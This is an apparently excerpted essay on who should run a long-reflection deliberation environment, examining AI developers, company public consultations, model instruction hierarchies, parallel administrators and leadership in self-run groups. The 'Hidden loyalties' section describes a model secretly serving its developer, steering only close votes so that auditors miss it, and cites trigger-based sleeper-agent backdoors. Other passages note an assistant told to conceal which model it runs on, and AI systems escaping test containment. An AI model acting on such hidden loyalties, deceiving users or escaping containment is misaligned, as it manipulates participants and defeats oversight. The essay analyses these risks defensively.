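Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, argues that a long reflection, in which humanity would avoid irreversible steps while it works out what is valuable, would require something close to world government. Ordinary life constantly produces such steps. Many small choices about work, technology and family point in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. While preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic means controlling a few specific dangers, preventing all such changes for centuries would mean supervising almost everything people do.

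Hanson also expects the pause to alter the values it was supposed to protect. People who grew up in a static world devoted to moral discussion would get used to it, and many would come to think it ideal. This would be administrator capture on the largest possible scale, since participants would approve of the arrangement because they had lived under it. It could happen even if every official were honest and had no opinion on any other moral question.

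Goldstein and Salib make a similar argument about economic growth. An economy growing at 3% a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, and that growth transforms society along the way. A 200-year reflection would have to block even modest growth to finish before such a transformation, and they ask whether it would also have to ban AI development and space settlement. If a long reflection means only that free societies keep debating their values, they reply that this has been happening for centuries and ask what its supporters are adding.

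Reaching the point where reflection can begin could require just as much power. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker suggests that eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a global government or one dominant power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

A defender could answer that a long reflection need only prevent changes that are impossible to reverse even in principle, which would permit much more ordinary life. But people could undo almost anything short of extinction with enough effort and resources, so somebody would have to decide how much is too much. Whoever made that decision could block any new technology or way of living by declaring it irreversible. A defender might also point out that most human societies changed slowly for thousands of years, but they did so without a government that stopped everyone from inventing things, which is what worries Hanson.

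Hanson's objection is much weaker against a voluntary environment for a few hundred people. A state could run one with a modest staff and a law against interfering with participants, while everyone else went on working, inventing and arguing. Hanson accepts that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible.

The number of people inside the environment also affects how well elections can control the administrator. If a government runs an environment for 300 volunteers, millions of voters who have never entered it can still judge the results and remove the government. If everyone is inside, the government has helped form the values voters use to judge it, and nobody is left outside to notice that those values have changed.

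## What happens when an AI developer is the administrator?

A reflection environment would need AI systems to filter messages from outside, tutor participants and perhaps lead their discussions. A few companies build the most capable systems, and one of these companies could run the whole environment. Unlike a government, it would have no police or army, and it would not be overseeing an inquiry into its own right to govern.

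A developer can also correct mistakes that other administrators can only report. If a tutoring system keeps slighting religious arguments, its developer can retrain it, while a university that rents the system has to ask the developer for help. Developers can act quickly, too. On 27 August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a public consultation, and sixteen days later it released changes based partly on them to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

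Written rules also help outsiders. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public document lets people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice, and OpenAI has released tests that compare its models with the Spec. But a company that can rewrite its rules in sixteen days can also rewrite them halfway through a reflection meant to last for years.

### The developer's stake in the answers

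Suppose participants spend a year asking whether AI systems can have interests of their own, or whether children should have AI companions. The answer to either question could restrict what the developer sells. A conclusion that nobody may own a conscious AI could threaten its whole business.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should think and act, describes Claude as central to the company's commercial success and that success as central to its mission. An administrator who believes this can steer participants away from a conclusion that would cost the company money and feel that humanity is better off for it. A promise to act in good faith would not prevent this, because the administrator need not be greedy or dishonest to do it.

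OpenAI (2025) addresses one form of the problem in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which prohibits its models from pursuing revenue for the company. If a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, the model should explain that the free plan may be enough. The rule covers what the model tries to achieve in a conversation, but not the staff who choose which questions participants will discuss. The same document lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the company's goals.

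### Who controls company consultations?

AI companies have already asked members of the public how AI should behave. These exercises took minutes or days and did not insulate participants from outside influence, so they provide little evidence about how people's values would change over months. They are better evidence about which decisions companies keep for themselves.

| Consultation | Who took part | Who set the questions | Who chose the participants | Who decided what to do with the results |
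|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams running their own trials | The teams, from a list OpenAI provided | OpenAI staff and outside experts chose the teams | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic and a partner, with additions from participants | Anthropic and its partner, through a survey company | Anthropic |
| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Meta, with Stanford researchers | Survey firms working with Meta and Stanford | Meta |
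| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The earliest of these programmes, announced in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic ways to decide what rules AI should follow. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the programme covered only the behaviour of models, although OpenAI recognised that other subjects, such as AI's economic impact, could benefit from democratic oversight. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 teams applied, and the main result inside the company was a new "Collective Alignment" team to build a process for using public input.

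Many of the grant teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. In a reflection environment, this gives power to whoever decides when to record opinions. Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave. A developer that recruits online may therefore unintentionally get a friendly group.

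Anthropic gave participants more control over the questions. It and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked people to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave and to add their own. The organisers removed some submissions, such as duplicates and hateful ones, and turned the most widely supported statements into a "public constitution". Its ideas overlapped by about half with those in Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic trained a small experimental model on each document. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

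Anthropic did not replace its own constitution with the public one. The clearest effect on a product came in 2024, when it added a principle from the exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, encouraging them to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. The change was real but small, given that about half of the public's ideas were missing from Anthropic's original constitution.

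In 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which it expects to keep revising. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to commit to consulting at least Amanda Askell, the Anthropic philosopher who led the writing, and the latest Claude Opus model before any change. He also asks it to commit to announcing publicly if it overrides either. The announcement would be useful, but Askell works for Anthropic and Claude is its product, so neither would be an independent check.

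Meta's forums had the most deliberation. In the first, in 2022, more than 6,000 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. In the 2023 forum, people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Both were Deliberative Polls, like the Tanzanian study of gas revenue. Most participants in 2023 said chatbots should be allowed to use people's past conversations if the companies told users. Meta did not commit to following the results, and it is hard to identify a feature that would have been different without them.

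### What OpenAI did with its answers

OpenAI's 2025 consultation is the most useful of the four because *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes its method and weaknesses in some detail. Each participant looked at between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had an AI system rank the same responses according to the Spec, and compared its rankings with the participants'.

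People agreed with the AI ranker about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that they largely agreed with the Spec, which is a stronger claim than the figure supports. If the figure is based on pairs of responses, ranking at random would produce 50% agreement. OpenAI had also trained the ranker on human preference data before giving it the Spec, so some of the agreement could come from that training. Running the ranker without the Spec, or with a Spec that had different rules, would show how much the Spec contributed.

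OpenAI also chose the four responses that participants ranked. It generated three to cover a range of realistic opinions and took the fourth from its GPT-4o model. A participant whose preferred answer was missing could criticise the options in writing but could not rank that answer first. This is a small form of agenda control, and it would matter more in an environment where people had come to find out what they valued.

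OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways:

- A reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI then used the ranker to select the proposals that brought its rankings closer to people's.
- A researcher read people's responses and proposed changes. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written reasons supported, opposed or did not address each one.

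The second method identified preferences the first missed, such as participants' wish for a model to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent. The first can handle far more responses, but its results depend on how one AI system interprets the Spec. OpenAI did not ask participants to review the final proposals from either method, and acknowledges that it may have misunderstood them.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. Before seeing the proposals, it expected to accept fewer changes to the Spec's higher-ranking rules. There was some good reason for caution, because participants judged single conversations. Someone who likes a persuasive political answer in one conversation may not have considered the effect of giving it to millions of people.

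These are reasonable grounds for rejecting a proposal, but a company that disliked the proposal could also use them as an excuse. An outsider could tell the difference only by knowing whether OpenAI had accepted equally risky proposals that it favoured. OpenAI released the participants' responses, so researchers can repeat the analysis and look for proposals it overlooked, but they cannot learn from this data what happened in the internal review.

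OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the consultation with several improvements in the Spec update of 12 September 2025. The update changed the text of the Spec but may not have changed how the models behave, since OpenAI acknowledges that they do not yet fully follow it.

In all four cases the company commissioned the process, helped run it and decided what to do with the results. Nothing suggests that any of them falsified an answer. They had little need to, because they chose the questions, which covered how their products should behave but not whether to build the next one.

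### How instructions limit what people learn

Without retraining an assistant, a company that controls its instructions can limit what users learn from it. OpenAI ranks instructions in layers, and higher layers override lower ones. OpenAI calls customers who build services on its models "developers", but "deployers" is clearer when the companies that make the models are also called developers.

| Level | Who can write instructions at this level | Examples |
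|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | No help with weapons of mass destruction; no pursuit of revenue for OpenAI |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age |
| Developer | The deployer | Discuss only cooking; do not give a pupil the full solution |
| User | The person in the conversation, with defaults from OpenAI | Be objective; do not lie |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as defaults that context can change | Tone and style |

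OpenAI makes objectivity and honesty user-level defaults, so a deployer's explicit instructions can override both. In one of its examples, a deployer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the assistant should say no and give reasons. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. In another example, a deployer tells the assistant to deflect questions about which model it runs on, and the assistant should claim not to be sure.

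Suppose an administrator rents such a model for a reflection environment and tells it to treat individual choice as the starting point and mention religious objections only if someone asks. A participant who asks for the main views on assisted dying gets a fluent, accurate answer that omits the religious objections. If she asks whether the assistant has instructions to leave anything out, it may decline to answer. By default it should decline rather than lie about confidential instructions, but she still won't know what is missing.

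OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and its separate usage policies prohibit some forms of deception. An administrator who told the assistant to frighten participants into agreement would clearly break these rules, but one who told it to begin with individual choice could describe this as a teaching method.

OpenAI also promises not to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. It encourages deployers to follow the same principles but does not require them to. A reflection environment commissioned by a government might not count as a consumer product even if OpenAI ran it, so the promise would need to cover it explicitly.

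OpenAI gives two reasons for trusting deployers with so much freedom: those who restrict their users too tightly should lose customers in an open market, and users can always turn to OpenAI's own products for a transparent alternative. These are fair points about a shopping assistant, but they don't apply behind a barrier that keeps participants away from competing assistants.

OpenAI says it updated the October 2025 text in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do. In March 2026, OpenAI again described truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that explicit instructions can override.

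Anthropic names three parties whose instructions Claude should weigh: itself, the "operators" who build services on Claude, and users. Operators can restrict what Claude does and stop users from changing those restrictions. Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can seek help elsewhere. That protects a customer who can use another website, but a participant in a sealed environment might have no other source of help.

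An independent administrator is also subject to the developer's control. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says the company may give Claude extra guidelines on specific subjects and wants Claude to prioritize them over more general helpfulness, though they should never conflict with the constitution. OpenAI can add system messages that a deployer may not know exist. An administrator that published all its own instructions might therefore still be unable to disclose everything the assistant had been instructed to do.

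Banning deployers from slanting an assistant would also create a problem. A religious school may want a tutor that teaches within its tradition, and many people would object to an AI company deciding which traditions may have one. But participants in a reflection environment have come to examine their beliefs, so they can reasonably insist on seeing the assistant's instructions, even if pupils at the school cannot.

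### Could an AI be a neutral administrator?

If every company and government has a stake in the conclusions, an AI system may seem like a better administrator. It would have no career to protect or friends to reward. It could apply the same rule to every group, and an auditor could rerun its decisions under different conditions. AI systems already have some of the necessary skills, as the Habermas Machine shows.

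But someone has to specify what neutrality means. OpenAI tells its models to describe the significant views on a moral question without taking a side, and to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and the evidence for it. That is sensible for someone who wants a quick overview of a debate, but as a rule for moral reflection it favours views that are already widely held. If 95% of respected thinkers in some past century had accepted slavery, dividing an hour's discussion by acceptance alone would have given the abolitionist view three minutes.

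OpenAI's models don't stay neutral about slavery. They should say plainly that it and other violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. Few people would want anything else, but this means OpenAI decides which moral questions are settled. A developer that thought animal farming was just as clearly wrong could train its model to say so. One that thought farming was clearly acceptable could have its model present objections as a fringe opinion, and both developers could honestly call their systems neutral.

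Greater intelligence would not remove the choice. In defending its use of written rules, OpenAI argues that a capable model can work out the right answer in mathematics, but that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values. The company also says it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey by judging what is good for society, because its training would shape those judgements and OpenAI would then be ruling on morality very broadly.

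Designing an AI administrator to follow instructions gives power to whoever writes them, while designing it to use its own judgement gives much of the power to whoever trained that judgement. A public body could train the system instead, but participants would then have to trust that body.

Changes to the rules can also shift power between these people. When OpenAI reorganised the Spec in early 2025, the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* pointed out that whoever held the top level could now change the other rules. In September 2025, OpenAI separated the top level from system messages, so that its own system messages could no longer override root rules. This reduces what an employee can do by secretly adding an instruction, but OpenAI still writes the root rules and can publish new ones.

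None of this makes an AI administrator worse than a human one, because a human chair also brings a lifetime of training that nobody can inspect. But a human chair leads one group at a time, while a developer could use the same model in every group, so any slant in the model would affect them all.

### Hidden loyalties

Critics can read a written rule, but developers can also train a preference into a model without recording it anywhere. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, warns that a company's leaders, or someone with enough access to its systems, could give AI models a hidden loyalty. Such a model would behave normally in tests and daily use while secretly serving one person or group. If AI systems help to build their successors, a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to them.

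Davidson and colleagues worry about people using AI to seize control of a country. In a reflection environment, a model with a hidden loyalty to its developer could serve that developer without doing anything dramatic. It might be fair on nearly every subject and favour the developer only when participants discussed AI companies and opinion was almost evenly divided. A small shift in individual votes can decide a close question, so the model would rarely need to risk steering participants.

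An auditor might easily miss this loyalty. Suppose it affects one conversation in 10,000, and the auditor reads 2,000 at random. The chance that the sample includes an affected conversation is about 18%. Reading 30,000 would raise the chance to about 95%, but the auditor would still have to recognise the slant, which might look like an ordinary difference in emphasis. If the loyalty appears only after a secret phrase, random sampling could miss it altogether.

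The auditor can do better by testing the subjects on which the developer has the most to gain. She could ask the model matched questions about its developer and a rival, and compare the answers. She would also want to examine the training data and the records of who had changed the model. Only the developer can give her these, so the audit depends on the developer's cooperation.

There is no public evidence that a major developer has given a model a hidden loyalty of this kind. Researchers have trained models to misbehave only in response to a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the behaviour survived standard safety training, which shows that a simple behaviour can be hidden. Hiding a loyalty that adapts to months of moral discussion would be harder, though a more capable model might manage it.

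### What outside checks exist?

Meta's Oversight Board is the most developed attempt by a technology company to set up an outside check on itself. It reviews decisions about what people may post on Meta's platforms. Meta put $130 million into a trust that funds the Board, and added $150 million in 2022. Because the trust pays the members, it is harder for Meta to punish a decision it dislikes, but Meta can still decide whether to add more when the money runs low.

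Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta has agreed to comply unless doing so would break the law. Meta must respond to the Board's recommendations on general policy but doesn't have to follow them. A board with the same powers over a reflection environment could reinstate an expert whom the administrator had excluded, but could only advise the administrator to change how it selects experts. Power over the selection rule would matter more, because a bad rule can exclude people whose names never reach the board.

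A board also needs information. When the Oversight Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked Facebook 46 questions. Facebook declined to answer seven, including some about how its platform's design might have amplified his posts. The Board embarrassed Facebook by publishing the refusals, but it could not make the company answer. A board overseeing a reflection environment would be in a similar position if it could read the transcripts but not the assistant's instructions.

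In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside a company could see things that a board reading documents from outside would miss. But Amodei was writing about the pace and safety of AI development, and an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities might never check whether a model favours one side of a moral argument.

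The evaluators' independence would depend partly on who pays them and whether they can publish without the company's permission. An evaluator who works beside the staff every day could also start to share their views, much as jurors can come to trust the deputies who look after them.

Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditor could be useful if its work included system instructions and training records. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a participant who believed a company had broken it could not sue the company under it.

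Both promises were less than a month old in early October 2026, so they had little track record. Developers already had a poor record of keeping environments sealed. During 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations from test environments that were supposed to contain them. Protecting people's discussions from outside influence is a different task, but an outside evaluator would have good reason to test a developer's barrier before anyone entered the environment.

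## Is it safer to have many separate administrators?

A reflection process could use several environments under different administrators, each with its own staff, experts and facilitators, and then compare or combine their conclusions. An administrator who steered participants would affect only one environment, and the results from the others might expose the steering. Participants who distrusted one administrator could also move to another environment.

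### Splitting up and meeting again

Christiano suggests something similar for Alice and Bob, his two rivals who need each other's arguments but might manipulate each other. They could deliberate separately, possibly for a very long time, and reconvene when both are ready. This would also make them less inclined to rush. While they keep talking, each has a reason to become smarter faster than the other, and the quickest way may be to rely on AI that neither should trust. However, they cannot really learn from each other while they are apart.

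Christiano points out that either Alice's or Bob's group may have turned adversarial in the meantime. Bob's administrator might have spent ten years teaching Bob's group that any concession to Alice's group is a defeat. Alice would then struggle to tell people with a polished case and hidden aims from people who had sincerely changed their minds. Christiano suggests two remedies he calls exotic. Each side could share details of its history, or both could join a new community whose origins they trust. But the history would have to come from the administrators' records, which an administrator who had steered a group would have good reason to edit.

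The groups may also return with unequal power, because competition continues outside while they deliberate. Alice may have become far more powerful than Bob. Both would have liked to promise each other fair treatment before they knew who would win, but once they know, it is too late. Christiano suggests a minimal early agreement, such as staying ignorant of who is winning until they have settled their terms. Administrators of parallel environments could more simply agree on how to combine their conclusions before anyone knows what those are.

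### The chance of losing a majority

Suppose there are nine environments, each with an independent 20% chance of capture, and the view held by at least five of them wins.

| Environments captured | Ways to pick them | Chance of each way | Total chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 | 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁴ = 0.000131 | 1.65% |
| 6 | 84 | 0.2⁶ × 0.8³ = 0.000033 | 0.28% |
| 7 | 36 | 0.2⁷ × 0.8² = 0.000008 | 0.03% |
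| 8 or 9 | 10 | 0.000002 or less | Under 0.01% |

These add up to about 2%, a tenth of the risk with a single environment.

Suppose all nine rent their AI from one supplier, and there is a 10% chance that someone compromises the supplier and every environment with it. In the other 90% of cases the 1.96% risk still applies, so the total risk is 10% + (0.9 × 1.96%), or about 12%. That is still much lower than the risk for one environment with the same supplier, which is 10% + (0.9 × 20%) = 28%. But adding more environments would barely help. Nineteen would bring the risk down to 10.1%, and no number could bring it below 10%.

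The next table shows the surprising effect of using more suppliers, which seems like the natural fix. In it, each supplier has an independent 10% chance of compromise, and all the captured environments push the same way.

| AI suppliers | Majority captured | All nine captured |
|---|---|---|
| One for all nine environments | 11.8% | 10% |
| Three, each serving three environments | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| Nine, one for each environment | 7.6% | 0.001% |

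Moving from one supplier to three slightly increases the risk of a captured majority. With three suppliers, there is a 27% chance that at least one is compromised, and whoever controls its three environments needs only two more for a majority. But the chance that all nine environments are compromised falls from 10% to about 0.1%. Having three suppliers therefore helps much more if outsiders take a single dissenting conclusion seriously than if they simply count conclusions, in which case it is of little use.

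When honest opinion is divided, counting conclusions can also magnify a captor's influence. Suppose each uncaptured environment is equally likely to support or oppose a view, and one outside party has a 20% chance of capturing each of nine environments. If that party favours the view, each environment has a 60% chance of supporting it (20% plus half of the remaining 80%), and a majority supports it 73% of the time. If the party opposes the view, a majority supports it only 27% of the time. The party's preference therefore changes the chance of support by 47 percentage points, compared with 20 points in a single environment. The effect is larger with nine because the party steers every environment it captures in the same direction. Administrators who steer towards their own different opinions would tend to cancel out, so separation works much better against them than against a rich outsider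 who can approach all nine.

### Do different AI systems make different mistakes?

The figures for three and nine suppliers assume that their systems fail independently. That might be true of deliberate sabotage, but it probably isn't true of ordinary bias. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If nine administrators each bought the best model available, their systems' errors would therefore be less independent than the figures assume.

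Later studies of newer tasks point the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, so the vote often rejected a correct answer. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Majority voting improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Still, programs from different models failed together less often than programs from the same model, so using different suppliers helps somewhat.

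Questions about values may not have right answers, as law and programming questions do. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested ten models on 3,000 real-life dilemmas and found that the values behind their choices correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, while the human participants differed widely. Overall value scores can match this closely even if models disagree about many particular dilemmas, but the result still suggests that renting models from several companies may not provide much moral variety.

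The meaning of such correlations is disputed. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the usual formula for averages, three sources with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones. But two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would also have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because they would make the same error each time. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, makes the more general point that models can agree more than chance predicts because some questions are harder than others. Spiro also found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus, though the study was too small to rule this out.

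Human administrators' mistakes can also have a common cause. Nine directors might have trained at the same few universities, depend on the same foundation for money, and hire facilitators from the same professional body. Their agreement would then be much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that unsteered participants would endorse a principle, and each environment reports their view correctly 80% of the time. If three independent environments all report an endorsement, your confidence should rise to 98%. If all three got their answer from the same source, it should rise only to 80%, as it would after one report.

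### Would competition keep administrators honest?

Separate environments might also restore some of the competition that insulation removes. Christiano and Wei Dai disagree on a point that determines how much this matters.

Dai thinks that today's standards of evidence and argument came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because societies adopted them to avoid conquest and keep up with their rivals' living standards. He expects standards to drift without such pressure. In his view, people choose beliefs, like clothes, partly to signal something about themselves, so beliefs follow fashion, and competition has so far favoured groups whose fashions happened to be useful. His evidence is mostly his own impression that political argument around him has got worse, and he does not claim direct evidence that such a decline would be permanent.

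Christiano sees little evidence of widespread permanent decline. He notes that insecure property and threats of violence seem to be essential to many of the scenarios where societies go badly backwards, and his proposal would protect people from both. Still, he calls losing the discipline of competition scary.

Both men guessed, without data or a model, how much of the future's potential value people will lose by deliberating badly. Dai said it could easily be more than 50%. Christiano guessed 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, plus another 10% from harder ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little about most of the second, so by his estimate competition would save about 5% of the future's value. His relative optimism therefore rests mainly on expecting people to recover from bad ideas without competition.

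Even if Dai is right, the kind of competition matters. Competition tests beliefs about how to win much better than beliefs about what is right. An army that misjudges its enemy loses battles, but a society that wrongly decides insects cannot suffer may be no weaker for it.

Environments would most likely compete for members, and that could make them worse. Christiano's example of safe competition is states trying to be good places to live. But people also like living among those who agree with them, so an administrator could attract members by offering comfort instead of scrutiny. Suppose two environments start with 1,000 people each. The first administrator challenges members' beliefs, and 20% of the remaining members leave each year. The second flatters them, and 5% leave each year. After five years, the first environment has 328 members and the second has 774. If influence is proportional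 to membership, the second has 70% of it, although nobody has shown that its members think better.

A commissioner could reduce this problem by giving each environment a fixed budget and assigning volunteers at random. Random assignment would also make it easier to tell whether environments differ because of their administrators or because of who joined. But a devout Catholic might reasonably refuse to spend a year under an administrator hostile to religion. Participants should at least have the right to leave, even if administrators gain nothing from new arrivals.

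### What happened to organisations run by token votes

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) try to operate without a central administrator. They manage software and money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and anyone who buys their tokens can usually vote in proportion to the number they hold. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 large DAOs using data from September 2025. In 39 of them (81%), the ten biggest holders had more than half the voting power.

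Some of this concentration came from a safety measure. To stop people from buying votes just before a ballot and selling them afterwards, some DAOs require voters to lock up their tokens. The measure seems to work, since none of the DAOs in the study that used it had suffered such an attack. But in Curve, one such DAO, holders must lock up their tokens for four years to get the most votes per token. Many want the income without the wait, so they give their tokens to an intermediary called Convex, which locks them up, keeps the votes and issues a substitute that holders can sell. Convex ended up with 53% of the voting power in Curve and 46% in Frax, a supposedly independent DAO.

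Shared software can have a similar effect. Many token holders assign their votes to delegates, and *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) reports that several major DAOs use the same website, Tally, to help token holders choose a delegate. By default, Tally lists the delegates with the most votes first, which Messias and Ide think helps the powerful become more powerful. A shared directory of reflection environments could likewise favor whichever environment was already largest.

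Liu, Ji and Lin (2026), in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, looked at the power to change the rules of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. Many competing services move its token, and none dominates. Yet two voting accounts together held enough tokens to reach the minimum turnout for changing the rules. Other holders could still outvote them, so the two accounts did not have full control. Still, counting operators is not enough to show that power is spread out. If nine environments share one charter, the written rules on what administrators may do, whoever can amend it can change the rules for all nine.

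Liu and colleagues also found that a standard measure of ownership concentration for Uniswap's token ranged from 109 to 2,336, depending on reasonable choices such as which holders to count. American competition authorities would class a market at 109 as unconcentrated and one at 2,336 as highly concentrated. A rule requiring "separate" administrators would also give different results depending on how they were counted, unless it specified in advance whether two organisations that share a funder or an AI supplier count as one.

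Token votes can be bought, but a reflection environment could give each participant one non-transferable vote, so the 81% figure doesn't predict what would happen there. The reason token holders gave up their votes is more relevant, because it resembles what happened in Ostbelgien, where part-time citizens gladly let full-time staff take over their work.

### What can outsiders learn by comparing results?

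Having separate administrators protects best against one administrator's personal opinions, one bribed official or one overbearing facilitator, because other environments are unlikely to have the same problem. Outsiders can also treat differing results as a warning, though they should expect many false alarms. If 60% of the population favours a policy, there is a roughly even chance that at least one of nine random groups of 40 will start with a majority against it, even with no steering.

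Outsiders could investigate a disagreement by swapping administrators or facilitators between environments and checking whether opinions follow the staff or stay with the participants. They could also test whether a majority depends on one cluster of similar environments by leaving that cluster out. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tried this on 319 cases in which a majority of AI judges had reached the wrong verdict. Removing one group of judges with similar errors corrected the verdict in 150 of them. Reflection environments would have no answer key, but a conclusion that lost its majority when the environments using one supplier were left out would deserve suspicion.

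Someone still has to combine the results, and that person also has agenda control. Suppose four environments conclude that nobody may own a conscious AI, three would allow ownership with strict welfare rules, and two would allow it freely. The person combining these conclusions could accurately report either that five of nine accept ownership or that seven of nine want strict limits or a ban. Publishing all nine conclusions, in wording the participants have approved, would leave less room for this choice.

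An environment run by dissenters might expose an assumption that all the other administrators share, but the dissenters would have to persuade a commissioner to fund them, and the commissioner may share the assumption too.

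## Can the participants run the environment themselves?

If every outside administrator brings its own interests or assumptions, the participants could run the environment themselves. They would admit newcomers, set the questions, invite the experts, chair the discussions and write the report. This appeals because no separate party could then steer them. There would be no steering power to measure, since there would be no separate administrator to swap for another.

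Running the environment themselves protects participants from capture only while the whole group does the work. If 300 participants each speak for five minutes before they decide which expert to invite, that one decision takes 25 hours. They will soon ask a few people to choose the experts, and those few can then steer the rest.

### Michels and the typographers

The sociologist Robert Michels made the classic argument that this always happens in his 1911 book *Political Parties*. He mainly studied the German Social Democratic Party, which was a hard test for his theory because it was committed to democracy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

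1. A large group cannot discuss and decide everything together, so it appoints delegates.
2. The work takes time and skill, so the delegates become full-time officials. They come to know the rules and the finances far better than ordinary members do, and they run the party's newspapers.
3. Most members stay away from meetings and are grateful to the people who do the work.
4. The officials depend on their posts for income and status, and start to treat whatever keeps them in office as good for the party.
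5. Members who want to remove them have to organise, and the process starts again under new leaders.

Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy. The second and third steps fit the citizens' council in Ostbelgien, which handed much of its work to its staff. The fourth step is more doubtful as a general law. Officials who know more than the members have power over them, but may still use it as the members would wish. The party leaders Michels studied also had an unusual amount to lose, since a former factory worker could rarely find another job as good.

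The best-known counter-example is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in their 1956 book *Union Democracy*. For decades the union had two rival parties, and its members repeatedly voted national leaders out of office. Printers often worked nights and spent their free time with other printers, so they had clubs and sports teams outside the leadership's control, where an opposition could form. Officials earned little more than skilled printers, which made losing an election bearable. The local branches were older than the national union and guarded their independence.

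So the iron law has at least one exception, although Lipset and his co-authors thought few other unions could meet the same conditions. A reflection environment could easily copy the pay rule by paying participants who do administrative work the same as everyone else. The clubs would be harder to copy, because opposition in the union grew in places its leaders did not run, and a sealed environment might have no such places.

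### Groups with no leaders at all

Participants could instead refuse to appoint anyone. Many groups in the American women's liberation movement did this around 1970. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), the feminist writer Jo Freeman argued that these groups ended up with leaders anyway, and that members had less control over them than they would have had over elected leaders.

She argues that any group that meets for long will develop some structure, because its members differ in talent, background and free time. If that structure is informal, the people who make the decisions are usually friends who talk between meetings, listen to one another more closely than to other members, and interrupt one another less. They need not be plotting anything. But only they know how the group really decides, and the group can't take away their power because it never gave it to them. People with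 full-time jobs have little chance of joining them, because making the right friends takes too many hours.

Freeman also noticed that a group that doesn't choose representatives gets them anyway. Journalists wanted someone to speak for the movement, so they picked women who had caught the public eye, and the movement could not dismiss them because it had never appointed them. A commissioner waiting for an environment's conclusions would also want a spokesperson. If the participants chose no one, the commissioner would probably listen to whoever was most articulate or most agreeable.

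Freeman was describing groups she knew and did not measure how often this happened. Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974) that the essay distorted what small leaderless groups were like and was destructive to the movement. Freeman herself supplies the best exceptions. She thought unstructured groups were excellent at getting women to talk about their lives, and that they could sometimes complete projects too, under four conditions:

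- The task is narrow and specific, such as producing a newspaper.
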